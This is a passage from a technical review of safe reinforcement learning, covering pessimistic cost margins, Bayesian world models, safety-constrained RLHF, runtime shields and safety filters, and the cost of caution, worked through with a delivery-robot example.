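Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, study an agent that knows neither its dynamics nor its costs but observes a noisy cost after every action. The agent also knows one policy that is strictly within budget. After n visits to a state and action at a given step, it estimates the cost there as

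average observed cost + (1 + H|S|) √(Z / n),

where H is the number of steps in an episode, |S| is the number of states, and Z grows logarithmically with the size of the problem and the required confidence. The factor H|S| covers errors in the estimated dynamics. The agent adds a larger bonus of the same form to the reward, so that it has a reason to visit unfamiliar places. It repeats the safe policy until that policy's own pessimistic cost is low enough, and then solves a linear program before each episode.

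Liu and his co-authors prove that, with high probability, no episode's expected cost exceeds the budget. The total reward lost to learning grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes, so the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero.

The paper has no experiments, and its constants are very large. For a grid of 100 cells with five actions, 20 steps per episode, 10,000 episodes and 95% confidence, the margin is about 10,700 / √n. Even an action that the agent took in every episode would have a margin above 100, although no real cost can exceed 1, so the agent would repeat its safe policy for all 10,000 episodes.

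Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021), in *DOPE*, implemented the algorithm and found the same problem in two much smaller tasks, one with three states and the other a media-streaming task with a 20-packet buffer. Over 20 runs of each, the algorithm never broke the constraint but kept to its safe policy for long stretches. Their own algorithm keeps the pessimistic cost estimate but also plans with the most favourable dynamics that fit the data. It had no violations either, and it found good policies much sooner. Avoiding violations therefore did not require excessive caution, at least in small problems where the agent observes its costs.

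Liu and colleagues also give a primal-dual algorithm for an agent that doesn't know a safe policy. The algorithm adds a shrinking amount to the total cost when it updates λ, and subtracts the margin from each step's cost instead of adding it. The agent may go over budget in early episodes, but the total excess stays below a constant however long it runs. Cautious episodes can offset unsafe ones in this total, which is reasonable for energy use but not for injuries.

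### Sampling whole worlds

*Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* (As, Usmanova and colleagues, 2022) applies the whole-trajectory approach to deep reinforcement learning. Its agent, LAMBDA, learns a world model, a neural network that predicts what the agent will see and what reward and cost it will receive. LAMBDA keeps an approximate posterior over the network's weights. To evaluate a policy, it draws five versions of the network from this posterior, simulates the policy in each, and uses the largest of the five cost estimates. It also uses the largest of the five reward estimates, to encourage exploration. The uncertainty is about the dynamics and about costs that the agent observes during training.

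LAMBDA uses the largest of five samples instead of κ. For a normal distribution, the largest is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. This method protects much less against an unlikely rule with a large cost. If the delivery robot drew five hypotheses and took the fastest route that none of them forbade, it would choose the courtyard 57% of the time, and 90% of the time none of the five would be H4. LAMBDA draws new samples at each update, which should reduce some of this noise.

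Yarden As and colleagues tested LAMBDA on six simulated navigation tasks with a cost budget of 25, using five random seeds. Its final policies had average costs between 9.1 and 23.1, within budget on every task. Three baselines that learned without a world model each exceeded the budget on at least two tasks. LAMBDA also needed only one or two million steps of experience, compared with at least ten million for the baselines.

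The results for reward are more mixed. LAMBDA averaged 1.53 times the reward of an unconstrained agent, and the best baseline averaged 0.70 times. But LAMBDA's lead comes entirely from one task, with a walking robot. On the other five, LAMBDA averaged 0.75 and that baseline 0.98, although the baseline exceeded the cost budget on all five. LAMBDA failed to learn one task in which the robot had to push a box that blocked its view of the goal, but succeeded when the researchers made the box partly transparent.

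When As and colleagues replaced the largest estimates with averages over the five models, the agent found policies that were less safe and earned less reward. This supports the method as a whole, but the change removed both the optimism about reward and the pessimism about cost, so the result doesn't show how much the cost margin contributed.

LAMBDA was also unsafe during training, when its costs averaged between 34 and 46 per 1,000-step episode on five of the six tasks, well over the budget. Safety during learning is an open question, according to As and colleagues.

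### A cost inferred from human judgements

The costs in these experiments came from a simulator. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) instead infers a cost from people's judgements and uses it to train language models. Annotators compare pairs of responses and mark which is more harmful. A cost model C learns to predict these choices, where the probability that response A is more harmful than response B is 1 / (1 + e^−(C(A) − C(B))). A separate reward model learns which responses people find more helpful.

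The method then has two stages. In training, a primal-dual scheme maximises helpfulness subject to

mean cost + K × standard deviation of cost ≤ τ,

where τ plays the part of the budget and K depends on the sample sizes and the allowed failure probability δ. Chittepu and colleagues make K larger than a standard statistical test would require, because training checks the model against the same data many times and can make it look safer than it is. In the second stage, the model answers prompts held out from training. If an upper confidence bound on its mean cost is within the limit, the method returns the model. Otherwise it returns no solution, and the developer may go back to the original model.

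The method provably returns an unsafe model with probability at most δ, assuming that the sample mean is normally distributed and that users' prompts resemble the test prompts. With δ = 0.1, all 30 trials on a small model produced a safe model. A method that failed 10% of the time would produce 30 safe models in a row about 4% of the time, so the result fits the guarantee. In one trial at each of five increasingly strict limits, the method met all five, while Safe RLHF, an earlier method with no margin, failed to meet the two strictest.

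However, the safety test used the same cost model as training. The standard deviation in the constraint measures how much cost varies between responses, not whether the cost model is right. Suppose the mean cost is −0.1, the standard deviation is 2 and the limit is 0. With 4,000 test prompts, the test adds a margin of only 0.04 and the trained model passes. If the mean varied across equally plausible cost models with a standard deviation of 0.3, adding a margin of one standard deviation would give 0.2 and the trained model would fail. Testing on more prompts would shrink the 0.04 margin but would not reduce the variation between cost models.

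The comparisons also don't determine where zero lies. The formula uses only the difference between two costs, so adding 5 to every cost would fit the judgements equally well and turn a safe average into an unsafe one. Safe RLHF has extra training terms that raise the cost of harmful responses and lower the cost of harmless ones. Chittepu and colleagues left these out, which makes a limit of zero hard to interpret.

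A test with a different judge is better evidence that the method reduces harm. On 100 new prompts, GPT-4o mini rated the method's responses less harmful than Safe RLHF's on 46 and more harmful on 29. It rated them more helpful on 55 and less helpful on 30. To cover errors in the inferred cost, a developer could train several cost models on resampled judgements and base the margin on how much their mean costs differ.

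### Does pessimism stop an agent from learning?

A margin is usually largest where the agent has least data, so a pessimistic agent avoids the places it would have to visit to shrink the margin. But without a margin, the agent may underestimate costs. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) argues that underestimated costs cause frequent violations during training, while overestimated costs discourage exploration. Its method is therefore designed to raise estimates mainly in high-cost regions.

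McCarthy and colleagues go further and use optimistic cost estimates during exploration. Their agent trains several cost estimators and subtracts a multiple of their disagreement from the average, which amounts to a negative κ. It uses this estimate only to choose which actions to try, but the policy it is learning still has to meet a CVaR limit.

They tested this in the maze where a risk-averse agent had taken neither path to the goal. The short path cost 2 normally and 20 if a guard was present, and the long path always cost 4. When the average cost of the worst 5% of outcomes was limited to 5, only the long path was acceptable.

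| Probability of a guard | Runs that found the long path: standard risk-averse agent | Runs that found the long path: optimistic exploration |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 60% | 100% |
| 0.10 | 30% | 80% |

Each figure comes from ten runs. If exploration made no difference, a gap at least this large in favour of optimism would occur about 4% of the time in each row, so the effect is probably real. The gains were smaller elsewhere. On a navigation task with a limit on the worst quarter of outcomes, reward rose from 32.1 to 32.8, well within the variation between runs. In a building-energy simulation, the agent reduced its penalty by about 8% and stayed within the cost limit.

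McCarthy and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee safety during exploration. Li, Kooij and Spaan address this in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) by limiting the cost of optimistic exploration and using conservative estimates to learn cost values. They report controlled costs during data collection in simulated navigation and driving tasks.

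The argument for optimism depends on the agent observing the costs it incurs, as all of these agents do. Suppose someone told the delivery robot after each trip whether it had broken a rule. One trip up the ramp would then show whether H4 is true. The robot would run a 0.02 risk of a single violation and could save 20 minutes on every later trip. That may well be worth it, unless the violation could cause permanent harm.

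A robot with only a fixed set of demonstrations gets no such report. After a hundred trips up the ramp, the probability of H4 is still 0.02 and the standard deviation of the ramp's cost is still 0.56. Optimistic exploration would give the robot more chances to break the rule and no way to find out that it had. The robot does learn about wheel slip and travel times from its trips, so it can shrink any margin for those, but not the margin for the unknown rule.

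This makes it risky to use a margin designed for ordinary reinforcement learning. A formula based on visit counts, like the one in Liu and colleagues, would reduce the ramp's margin by a factor of ten after a hundred visits, even though the robot had learned nothing about whether the ramp was allowed. For an inferred constraint, the margin should depend on the evidence about the rule. New demonstrations near the uncertain boundary, like those Qiu and colleagues request, can reduce it, and so can asking the site manager about the ramp.

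## Checking each action at run time

A shield, or safety filter, checks each action just before the robot carries it out and replaces the action if it looks unsafe. Unlike the earlier methods, which build caution into the policy, a shield leaves the policy unchanged. In the delivery example, suppose the company trained the robot only for speed, so it heads for the corridor. A shield that blocks any action with more than a 5% probability of leading to a violation keeps the robot out of the corridor and the courtyard but lets it take the 20-minute ramp.

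### Why separate the check from the policy

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) brought shields to reinforcement learning. The shield either gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from or corrects the agent's choice afterwards. Both versions need only the agent's inputs and outputs, so they work even when the agent is a neural network that nobody can interpret.

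The designer computes the shield from a safety rule and a rough model of the environment. That model can leave out everything that doesn't affect safety, so it is often far smaller than the full model. In one PAC-MAN maze, the full model had about 10^50 states and the part relevant to safety had about 10^12. Engineers can also test the shield separately from the policy and keep it when they replace the policy.

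When constraints are inferred, a shield can also use the latest posterior. If the site manager says the ramp is off limits, the shield can block it on the next trip without anyone retraining the policy.

### Blocking actions above a risk threshold

The original shield blocks every action that could lead to a violation, which may rule out almost everything when chance plays a part. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, therefore use probabilities. Let q_H(s, a) be the probability of a violation within H steps if the agent takes action a in state s and then acts as safely as possible. A shield with a fixed threshold blocks a if

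q_H(s, a) > p_max.

Jansen and colleagues instead compare each action with the safest one available. Their shield permits a only if

δ · q_H(s, a) ≤ min over a′ of q_H(s, a′),

where δ is a setting between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.5, an action can be at most twice as risky as the safest one. This rule always leaves at least one action, whereas a fixed threshold can block them all.

The relative rule does not suit the delivery robot well. The detour has zero risk, so for any δ above 0 the rule permits only zero-risk routes, and the robot must obey every hypothesis. A fixed threshold of 0.05 permits the ramp.

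Jansen and colleagues tested their shield on PAC-MAN with a horizon of ten steps. Over 300 training games against one ghost, the agent won 84% with the shield and 4% without it. These win rates were 40% and 4% against two ghosts, and 7% and 1% against three. The agent never won against four, although the shield still improved its score. In a simulated warehouse, shielding the eight crossings nearest the exit raised the success rate from 16% to 71%. The rules were known in both tests, and the uncertainty was about how the ghosts or other vehicles would move.

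### Looking beyond the next state

A shield that checks only the next state can let the robot enter a place it cannot safely leave. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car that is heading for a cliff and has to brake long before it is one step from the edge.

Suppose the ramp is four cells long and too steep to stop or turn round on, and H4 forbids only the top cell. A one-step check finds nothing wrong with the first three cells. Once the robot reaches the third, its only remaining action is to enter the top cell. The shield therefore has to detect the risk before the robot enters the ramp, which takes a horizon of at least four steps.

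For a known set of forbidden states, the shield can calculate this risk backwards. Let V_h(s) be the lowest achievable probability of a violation within h steps from state s. It is 1 if s is forbidden. Otherwise V_0(s) = 0, and for h ≥ 1:

q_h(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) V_{h−1}(s′)

V_h(s) = min over a of q_h(s, a)

Longer horizons take more computation and let model errors build up, but a check with a short horizon can miss a trap. Jansen and colleagues report that a ten-step horizon was too short to keep PAC-MAN from being encircled by three or four ghosts.

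An unknown rule makes the calculation harder. A designer might calculate the risk under each hypothesis and average the results, but this can be badly wrong. Suppose a one-way passage leads to a fork. One hypothesis forbids the left branch, the other forbids the right, and each has probability 0.5. A safe branch exists under either hypothesis, so both calculations give a risk of zero, and so does their average. But the robot doesn't know which branch is safe, so its real risk is 0.5. The average wrongly assumes that the robot will learn the rule before it reaches the fork. The shield should instead calculate

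min over π of Σ_θ p(θ | D) · P(violation within H steps | a, π, θ),

which requires the robot to follow the same policy π whichever hypothesis is true.

### Changing the action as little as possible

When actions are continuous, such as speeds and steering angles, a filter can adjust an action instead of blocking it. For each hypothesis θ, the designer defines a barrier function h_θ(x) that is positive in permitted states, zero on the boundary and negative in forbidden states. If the policy proposes action u_prop in state x, the filter solves:

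minimise ‖u − u_prop‖²

subject to h_θ(f(x, u)) ≥ (1 − b) h_θ(x) for every θ in the credible set C

Here f predicts the next state, and b is a setting between 0 and 1. If h_θ measures distance to the boundary, each step can reduce that distance by at most a fraction b.

For example, suppose b = 0.5 and a forbidden area begins either 1 metre or 2 metres ahead. The policy proposes a step of 1.2 metres. The step can be at most 0.5 metres if the area begins at 1 metre, and at most 1 metre if it begins at 2 metres, so the filter shortens it to 0.5 metres.

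The prediction f may also be wrong. Zhou, Zhang and Luo (2025), in *Computationally and Sample Efficient Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Adaptive Conformal Prediction*, require the barrier condition to hold by a margin S large enough to cover a chosen share of past prediction errors. With S = 0.2 metres, the permitted step falls to 0.3 metres. They assume that the boundary is known and the dynamics are uncertain, so a robot that is unsure of both needs the credible set as well as S.

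Barrier filters can fail in the same way as one-step checks. A vehicle moving at 2 metres per second that can brake at 1 metre per second squared needs 2 metres to stop. If it is 1 metre from the boundary, its distance is positive but it can't avoid crossing. The barrier function should therefore subtract the stopping distance from the distance to the boundary. The fork is also a problem for barrier filters, because each hypothesis alone leaves a safe branch, but no action satisfies both conditions. The filter then needs a fallback, such as stopping earlier.

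### Learning from people who stop the robot

The quadcopter method of Feldman and colleagues flags states close to the points where people stopped unsafe runs. The main question is how close a state must be to be flagged.

For each of the N stopping points, the method finds the distance to its nearest neighbor among the others. It sets the radius to the k-th smallest of these distances, where k is (N + 1)(1 − ε) rounded up. A new stopping point from the same policy is equally likely to have any rank among the N + 1 points, so it falls within the radius with probability at least 1 − ε. With 25 stopping points and ε = 0.10, the radius is the 24th smallest distance. In practice, Feldman and colleagues subtract the squared distance to the nearest safe state from the squared distance to the nearest stopping point. This reduces false alarms and keeps the guarantee.

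The quadcopter's usual controller plans several steps ahead. If any planned state is in the flagged region, a backup mode takes over and steers the quadcopter towards the nearest recorded safe flight. The usual controller resumes once the quadcopter is close to that flight and the predicted time of danger has passed, or after a time limit.

They first tested this in simulation with obstacles that the controller didn't know about, using 25 stopping points and 50 test flights for each modified controller:

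| Controller | Flights with a collision |
|---|---|
| Original | 52% |
| Backup mode near the flagged region | 14% |
| Avoids the flagged region at all times | 32% |
| Pays a penalty for entering the flagged region | 30% |
| Switches to a recovery policy when a learned risk estimate is high | 50% |

For the hardware test, one researcher watched 100 simulated flights through a model of the test room and stopped 52 because the quadcopter flew too close to a table, tried to go under it, went through a ladder, or passed too near a gate. The team set ε to 0.096, aiming for an unsafe rate of 0.096 × 0.52, or about 5%. This target assumes that the backup mode rarely fails once it takes over.

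They then made 30 real flights, five for each of six combinations of start and goal. The quadcopter flew higher over the table than it had under the original controller in simulation, and it did not get stuck near the gate or fly through the ladder. Its danger score mostly stayed below the alert level. In one flight the score spiked as the quadcopter headed for the ladder, and the quadcopter then moved aside.

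These results are promising, but Feldman and colleagues describe the flight paths without giving a failure rate, and they compare these paths with simulated flights of the original controller. Thirty flights are also too few to confirm the 5% target, because a 5% failure rate would mean only one or two failures.

### What the warning guarantee leaves out

The guarantee covers only missed unsafe runs, so it doesn't limit the rate of false alarms or the probability that an unflagged state or run is unsafe.

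A system that ignored the robot and raised an alarm at random on 90% of runs would meet the guarantee for ε = 0.10. Suppose 520 of 1,000 runs are unsafe. The random system would miss 52 of them and leave 48 safe runs unflagged, so 52% of unflagged runs would be unsafe, the same as with no warning system. A system that missed 52 unsafe runs but raised alarms on only 20% of safe ones would leave 384 safe runs unflagged, so 12% of unflagged runs would be unsafe. A designer who wants to cap this share therefore also needs to know the false-alarm rate and how often the policy is unsafe.

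### Treating unfamiliar situations as unsafe

Because a robot that works from camera images has no simple list of states to check, some filters use a world model, which compresses images into a latent state z and predicts how actions will change it. The filter learns a value V(z), which estimates how close the robot will come to failure from z even if it acts as safely as possible. The filter allows a proposed action if V is above a small margin in the predicted next state. Otherwise it substitutes the action that keeps V highest. Because V accounts for later steps, the filter can avoid places with no safe way out.

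The world model's predictions can be wrong in situations outside its training data. In one simulation, when a car drove into a forbidden area missing from the training data, the model predicted that the car would jump to a safe place. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) therefore train several predictors and measure epistemic uncertainty by how much the predictors disagree. Their filter treats any transition with too much disagreement as a failure, so V steers the robot away from unfamiliar situations as well as known dangers.

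The test used a simulated robot arm that had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without knocking off the top one. Each result comes from 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Ran out of time | Share filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Also avoids high epistemic uncertainty | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
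| Also avoids high total uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

The last filter measured disagreement without separating aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. It had the fewest failures but left more than a quarter of the tasks unfinished, so separating the two seems worthwhile. Seo and colleagues tested filters on a real robot playing Jenga by replaying 50 action sequences that had toppled the tower. The uncertainty-aware filter prevented more failures than the one based only on past failures.

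Seo and colleagues also set their threshold by conformal prediction, but their guarantee differs from Feldman and colleagues'. They calibrate on familiar transitions, which limits how often the filter mistakes a familiar transition for an unfamiliar one, but nothing limits the share of dangerous transitions it misses. They acknowledge that their guarantee covers only this component, not the safety of the whole filter.

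The approach can work without any examples of failure. In a simulated driving test, the filter used 1,000 safe drives to identify the unsafe region with 94% balanced accuracy. The drives presumably covered most of the safe area, so most unfamiliar places were unsafe. The delivery robot's demonstrations cover only the outer road, so this filter would probably treat all three shorter routes as unsafe and send the robot on the detour.

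### Changing the margin during operation

Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*, adjust a filter's caution as the robot operates. Their controller predicts how far inside the permitted region the next state will be, and requires this distance to exceed a margin based on past prediction errors. The margin is set so that a share m_k of past errors exceeded it. After each step, the controller updates this share:

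m_{k+1} = m_k + α(m* − e_k(1 + w c_k)).

Here m* is the target and α is a step size. The indicator e_k is 1 if the latest error exceeded the margin and 0 otherwise, c_k is the severity of any violation on a scale from 0 to 1, and w is the weight on severity.

Suppose α = 0.05, m* = 0.10 and w = 9. An error within the margin raises m by 0.005, which makes the controller slightly less cautious. An error that exceeds the margin lowers m by 0.045 if it causes no violation, and by 0.495 if it causes the worst possible violation. Standard adaptive conformal inference sets w to zero, so it lowers m by the same amount after a slight violation as after the worst possible one.

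Wu and colleagues prove that the long-run share of steps that violate the constraint is at most m* and the average severity is at most m*/w. On a simulated car-control task with m* = 0.10, 1.53% of steps violated the constraint under their method, compared with 5.98% under the standard method. Average severity was about 79% lower, and task performance was about 7% worse.

The proof assumes that the constraint is known and that some action, such as emergency braking, always satisfies the controller's condition. The method therefore handles uncertainty about how the robot moves near a boundary, but not about where the boundary is. If the delivery robot learns that it has broken a rule on the ramp, it should update its posterior and stop using the ramp, rather than continue under a target that allows violations on up to 10% of steps.

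### When the constraint model is wrong

A shield cannot repair a wrong constraint model. If the posterior leaves out H3, the shield lets the robot into the courtyard even when H3 is true. A shield that uses the planner's posterior can catch errors caused by bad training or a software fault, but not the planner's mistakes about the rules.

Feldman and colleagues measured how missing data affected the warning system. When their stopping points came only from flights that started in one half of a room, the system missed many more failures as flights from the other half became more common. When a quarter of the training flights came from the other half, the miss rate stayed near the 5% target regardless of the mix. Including every kind of failure mattered more than matching how often each kind occurred.

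A shield is more likely to catch errors in the posterior if it uses different evidence than the posterior does. For example, a planner could learn from demonstrations and its shield from runs that people stopped.

### When the shield changes where the robot goes

Frequent intervention can take a robot to states its policy was not trained on and can invalidate the shield's calibration. This probably explains why the quadcopter that always avoided the flagged region still collided in 32% of flights, mostly at obstacle corners. The region covered most of the original controller's failures, but the new controller stayed out of it, so its failures happened elsewhere. The backup mode keeps the original controller running until an alert, so the calibration remains valid up to that point.

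Other people's reactions can cause the same problem. If a car drives more aggressively, pedestrians behave differently, and data from the earlier driving no longer describe them. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) recalibrates after each batch of runs and adds a margin for the largest change in pedestrians' movements that the next policy update could cause. Its guarantee requires a known limit on how strongly pedestrians react and a first policy that is already safe.

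Designers can also train the policy with the shield in place, as Alshiekh and Jansen and their colleagues did. The policy then gets practice in the states the shield takes it to. But the policy may come to depend on the shield, so engineers should be wary of removing or loosening it later.

### Risk over a whole run

Limiting the risk of each action does not limit the risk of a whole run. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three stages. At each of the first two, the agent can choose a safe action or one with a 0.1 probability of failure. The last stage has an unavoidable 0.1 probability of failure.

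Suppose a shield has a threshold of 0.2. At the first stage, the risky action followed by the safest later actions gives a total risk of 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, so the shield permits it. If the agent survives, the same calculation permits the risky action at the second stage. A policy that takes both risky actions has a risk of 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271, which is above the threshold. This can happen because each check is calculated as if later actions will be as safe as possible, and it leaves out the risk already taken. Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that their shield can permit a sequence of bad choices in this way.

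Keeping a record of past risk helps, but Heck and colleagues prove that no shield can always permit every acceptable policy and block every unacceptable one. Suppose a robot enters an east or west room with equal probability. Each room has a safe exit and a forbidden one, and the designer accepts a 0.5 probability of violation. An acceptable policy can therefore use the forbidden exit in either room, but not in both. When the robot is in the east room, the shield has no information about what the policy would have done in the west room, so it must either block some acceptable policies or permit an unacceptable one.

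Heck and colleagues propose several compromises. Their optimistic shield assumes the safest behaviour in the other room, so it permits both forbidden exits and the total risk can reach 1. Their pessimistic shield assumes the worst behaviour there and blocks both exits. In their experiments, it permitted no more than a shield that allows only the safest actions. A third kind starts by allowing only the safest actions and adds others between runs, after checking that the riskiest policy it would then permit is still within the limit. It might permit the forbidden exit in the east room and then block the one in the west. This third kind was safe and much more permissive than the pessimistic shield, but it can require a large record of past situations and actions.

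If the shield could add an action during a run, it would permit the forbidden exit in whichever room the robot entered. Each decision would look acceptable by itself, but the total risk would be 1. A shield that uses the latest posterior could have a similar problem, so designers should be careful about letting it permit new actions during a run.

These proofs assume a known model in which the agent observes the state. With an inferred constraint, the agent can't observe the true rule. Repeated trips up the ramp also share the same risk from H4, so a shield that added up the risk of each trip would be too strict.

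## What caution costs

If a designer sets the risk level too strictly, the robot takes long routes to avoid breaking rules that don't exist, and if the level is too lax, the robot breaks real ones. In the delivery example, a robot that knew the rules would average 12 minutes per trip. It would take the 10-minute corridor under H1 and H4, the courtyard under H2, and the ramp under H3. Always taking the ramp would add 8 minutes to that average, and always taking the detour would add 28.

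### Behaviour changes in jumps

The table shows what each step towards a safer route costs, and which risk levels lead the robot to take it.

| Route | Minutes | Probability of a violation | Extra minutes per percentage point of risk removed | Chosen with a chance constraint | Chosen with CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 10 | 0.38 | – | ε of 0.38 or more | β up to 0.24 |
| Courtyard | 14 | 0.08 | 0.13 | ε from 0.08 to 0.38 | Never |
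| Ramp | 20 | 0.02 | 1 | ε from 0.02 to 0.08 | β from 0.24 to 0.92 |
| Detour | 40 | 0 | 10 | ε below 0.02 | β above 0.92 |

As the robot becomes more cautious, removing each additional percentage point of risk takes a longer delay. The first 4 minutes of delay remove 30 percentage points of risk, and the last 20 minutes remove only 2.

The route changes only at a few thresholds. Lowering ε from 0.37 to 0.09 has no effect, but lowering it from 0.021 to 0.019 doubles the length of the trip. With CVaR, the robot takes the ramp at β = 0.25 and still at β = 0.90, but switches to the detour just above 0.92. A designer who tried only β = 0.50, 0.70 and 0.90 might conclude that the setting doesn't matter.

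The robot never takes the courtyard under a CVaR limit, so no CVaR setting gives the same behaviour as a chance constraint with ε = 0.10.

Jumps are smaller when the robot can adjust its path continuously. The far edge of the earlier obstacle was equally likely to be anywhere from 1 to 5 metres beyond its near edge, so a path around the far side must pass 5 − 4ε metres beyond the near edge. Tightening ε from 0.10 to 0.05 therefore moves the path by only 20 centimetres. But if a wall stands 4.7 metres beyond the near edge, no path on that side is acceptable for ε below 0.075, and the robot must go another way.

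Randomising also smooths the response, at least in theory. If the delivery robot could mix routes and had to keep only its expected cost within a CVaR limit, its average trip would lengthen gradually to 20 minutes at β = 0.92 and then stay there. Even at β = 1, it could take the corridor on half its trips, the ramp on a quarter and the detour on the rest, because its expected cost would be at most 1 under every hypothesis. However, each trip would then have about a 19.5% chance of using a forbidden route.

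### Setting a table under 25 possible rules

Shah, Li and Shah (2020), in *Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)*, measured the effect of caution with a posterior learned from people. Their robot had to set a dinner table with eight objects. Its possible rules were formulas in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order and time, such as "the small plate must not go down before the dinner plate". They compared four criteria:

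- **Most likely:** satisfy the most probable formula.
- **Maximum coverage:** satisfy as many formulas as possible, whatever their probabilities.
- **Minimum regret:** maximise the sum of P(φ) · s(φ) over all formulas φ, where s(φ) is 1 if the robot satisfies φ and −1 if it doesn't.
- **Chance constrained:** maximise the same sum over a credible set that holds at least a 1 − ε share of the probability.

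Two of these names could mislead. Maximising the sum in the third criterion just minimises the probability of a violation, because the sum equals 2p − 1, where p is the probability that the robot satisfies the true formula. A delivery robot using this criterion would take the detour, however long it was. This differs from the usual meaning of regret, which is how much worse an outcome is than the best one available to someone who knew the truth. The fourth criterion can be stricter than a true chance constraint, because its credible set is fixed.

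Maximum coverage can be risky when the formulas' probabilities are uneven. In one of the paper's small examples, the agent satisfied two formulas with probabilities of 0.05 and 0.15 and ignored a third, incompatible formula with a probability of 0.80. Shah and his co-authors recommend maximum coverage when the formulas come from different experts and each represents one person's view.

For the table-setting test, they used a posterior from 30 demonstrations. It contained 25 formulas, and the true one was the fourth most likely. The true formula required placing the dinner plate, small plate and bowl in that order, which left 6,720 valid orderings of the eight objects. They trained one agent for each of three criteria, with two risk levels for the chance-constrained one, and ran each agent 20,000 times in simulation.

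| Criterion | Formulas considered | Violations | Distinct orderings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely | 1 | 10,080 | 10,215 |
| Chance constrained, ε = 0.3 | 3 | 13 | 4,882 |
| Chance constrained, ε = 0.1 | 4 | 5 | 4,253 |
| "Minimum regret" | 25 | 3 | 1,962 |

Nearly all of the safety gain came from the first step, which was to consider three formulas instead of one. The most likely formula lacked an ordering rule that the true formula contained, and the agent that relied on it alone broke the rule in half its runs. Considering two more formulas almost eliminated violations, even though the true formula still wasn't among them. Presumably the three formulas together required the right stacking order. A planner can therefore avoid breaking a rule from a formula it has left out, if the formulas it keeps impose similar requirements.

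Increasing caution further, from 3 formulas to 25, prevented only ten more violations in 20,000 runs, and some of that difference could come from training because each row has only one trained agent. The same change reduced the number of distinct orderings from about 73% of the valid ones to 29%.

Shah and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between risk and creativity, but the number of orderings overstates how creative the least cautious agent was. It produced 10,215 orderings when only 6,720 were valid, so at least 3,495 were wrong. Variety among valid orderings is useful mainly when something blocks the usual order, and even the "minimum regret" agent had enough variety to handle that. When an object was hidden from a real robot arm, the arm placed the other objects first and then waited for the hidden one to reappear.

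Considering more formulas also takes more computation. The planner needed 353 states to track progress on 3 formulas and 3,025 to track 25. The table itself had 256 possible states, so the full problem with 25 formulas had 774,400 states.

### Choosing how strict a learned constraint should be

In the table-setting test, the posterior was already computed when the designer chose how much of it the plan had to satisfy. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, by Subramanian and colleagues, instead sets the level of caution during learning. The designer supplies a confidence level λ, and the method is designed to learn a constraint that is at least as strict as the true one with probability λ.

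Let φ(τ) be the share of people who would judge a trajectory τ to be safe. The learner represents its belief about this share with a Beta distribution, a standard distribution for an unknown proportion. A neural network compares τ with every demonstration and turns the comparisons into fractional counts of evidence for and against τ being allowed. The method uses the 1 − λ quantile of the distribution as its estimate φ*(τ), so that φ(τ) is at least φ*(τ) with probability λ.

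For example, three counts in favour and none against give a Beta(4, 1) distribution with a mean of 0.80. The estimate is 0.74 at 70% confidence and 0.56 at 90%. With 18 counts in favour, the estimates rise to 0.94 and 0.89. Requiring more confidence lowers the estimate, and more evidence raises it. The learner alternates between training a policy under the constraint given by φ* and updating the network so that the demonstrations remain likely.

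Subramanian and colleagues tested confidence levels of 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% on a simulated two-legged robot that had to avoid moving too far backwards, using 150 expert trajectories at each level. As confidence rose, the violation rate and the reward both fell. Across their simulated robot tasks, they found that 70–80% gave the best balance. That range reflects how they weighed reward against violations in simulation, so it would be a poor default for a robot that could injure someone.

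At the same 80% confidence level, the walking robot earned more reward when it had more demonstrations. Its violation rate eventually fell below 20% with 100, 200 or 300 of them. A designer can use these results to decide whether to collect more data or accept less confidence. The posterior mean is less useful for this because it doesn't reflect how much evidence supports it. In the example above, the lower quantiles rise more than the mean as evidence accumulates, because the distribution also becomes narrower.

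### Is confidence the same as a low violation rate?

Subramanian and colleagues expect a violation rate below 30% at 70% confidence, and they report meeting this on four of five robot tasks. But confidence is the probability that the learned constraint is strict enough, which is different from the violation rate, the share of runs that break the true constraint.

Suppose cars must keep at least 20 metres apart. If the method learns a limit of 21 metres, a car that obeys it never breaks the true rule. If the method learns 19 metres, a car that obeys it may follow at 19 metres and break the true rule on every trip. With 70% confidence, the probability that the learned limit is too loose can be up to 30%. If the car always obeys the learned limit, at most 30% of trips would then be violations, averaged over many roads with different rules. On any one road, the rate could be close to zero or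 close to 100%. A constraint that is too loose only in places the policy never visits causes no violations.

The method also applies its confidence level to each trajectory separately, but a policy chooses among many. Suppose it compares ten trajectories, and each one's estimate independently has a 0.70 probability of being cautious enough. The probability that all ten estimates are cautious enough is about 0.03. If a trajectory wrongly looks safe because its estimate is not cautious enough, and it earns a high reward, the policy will probably choose it.

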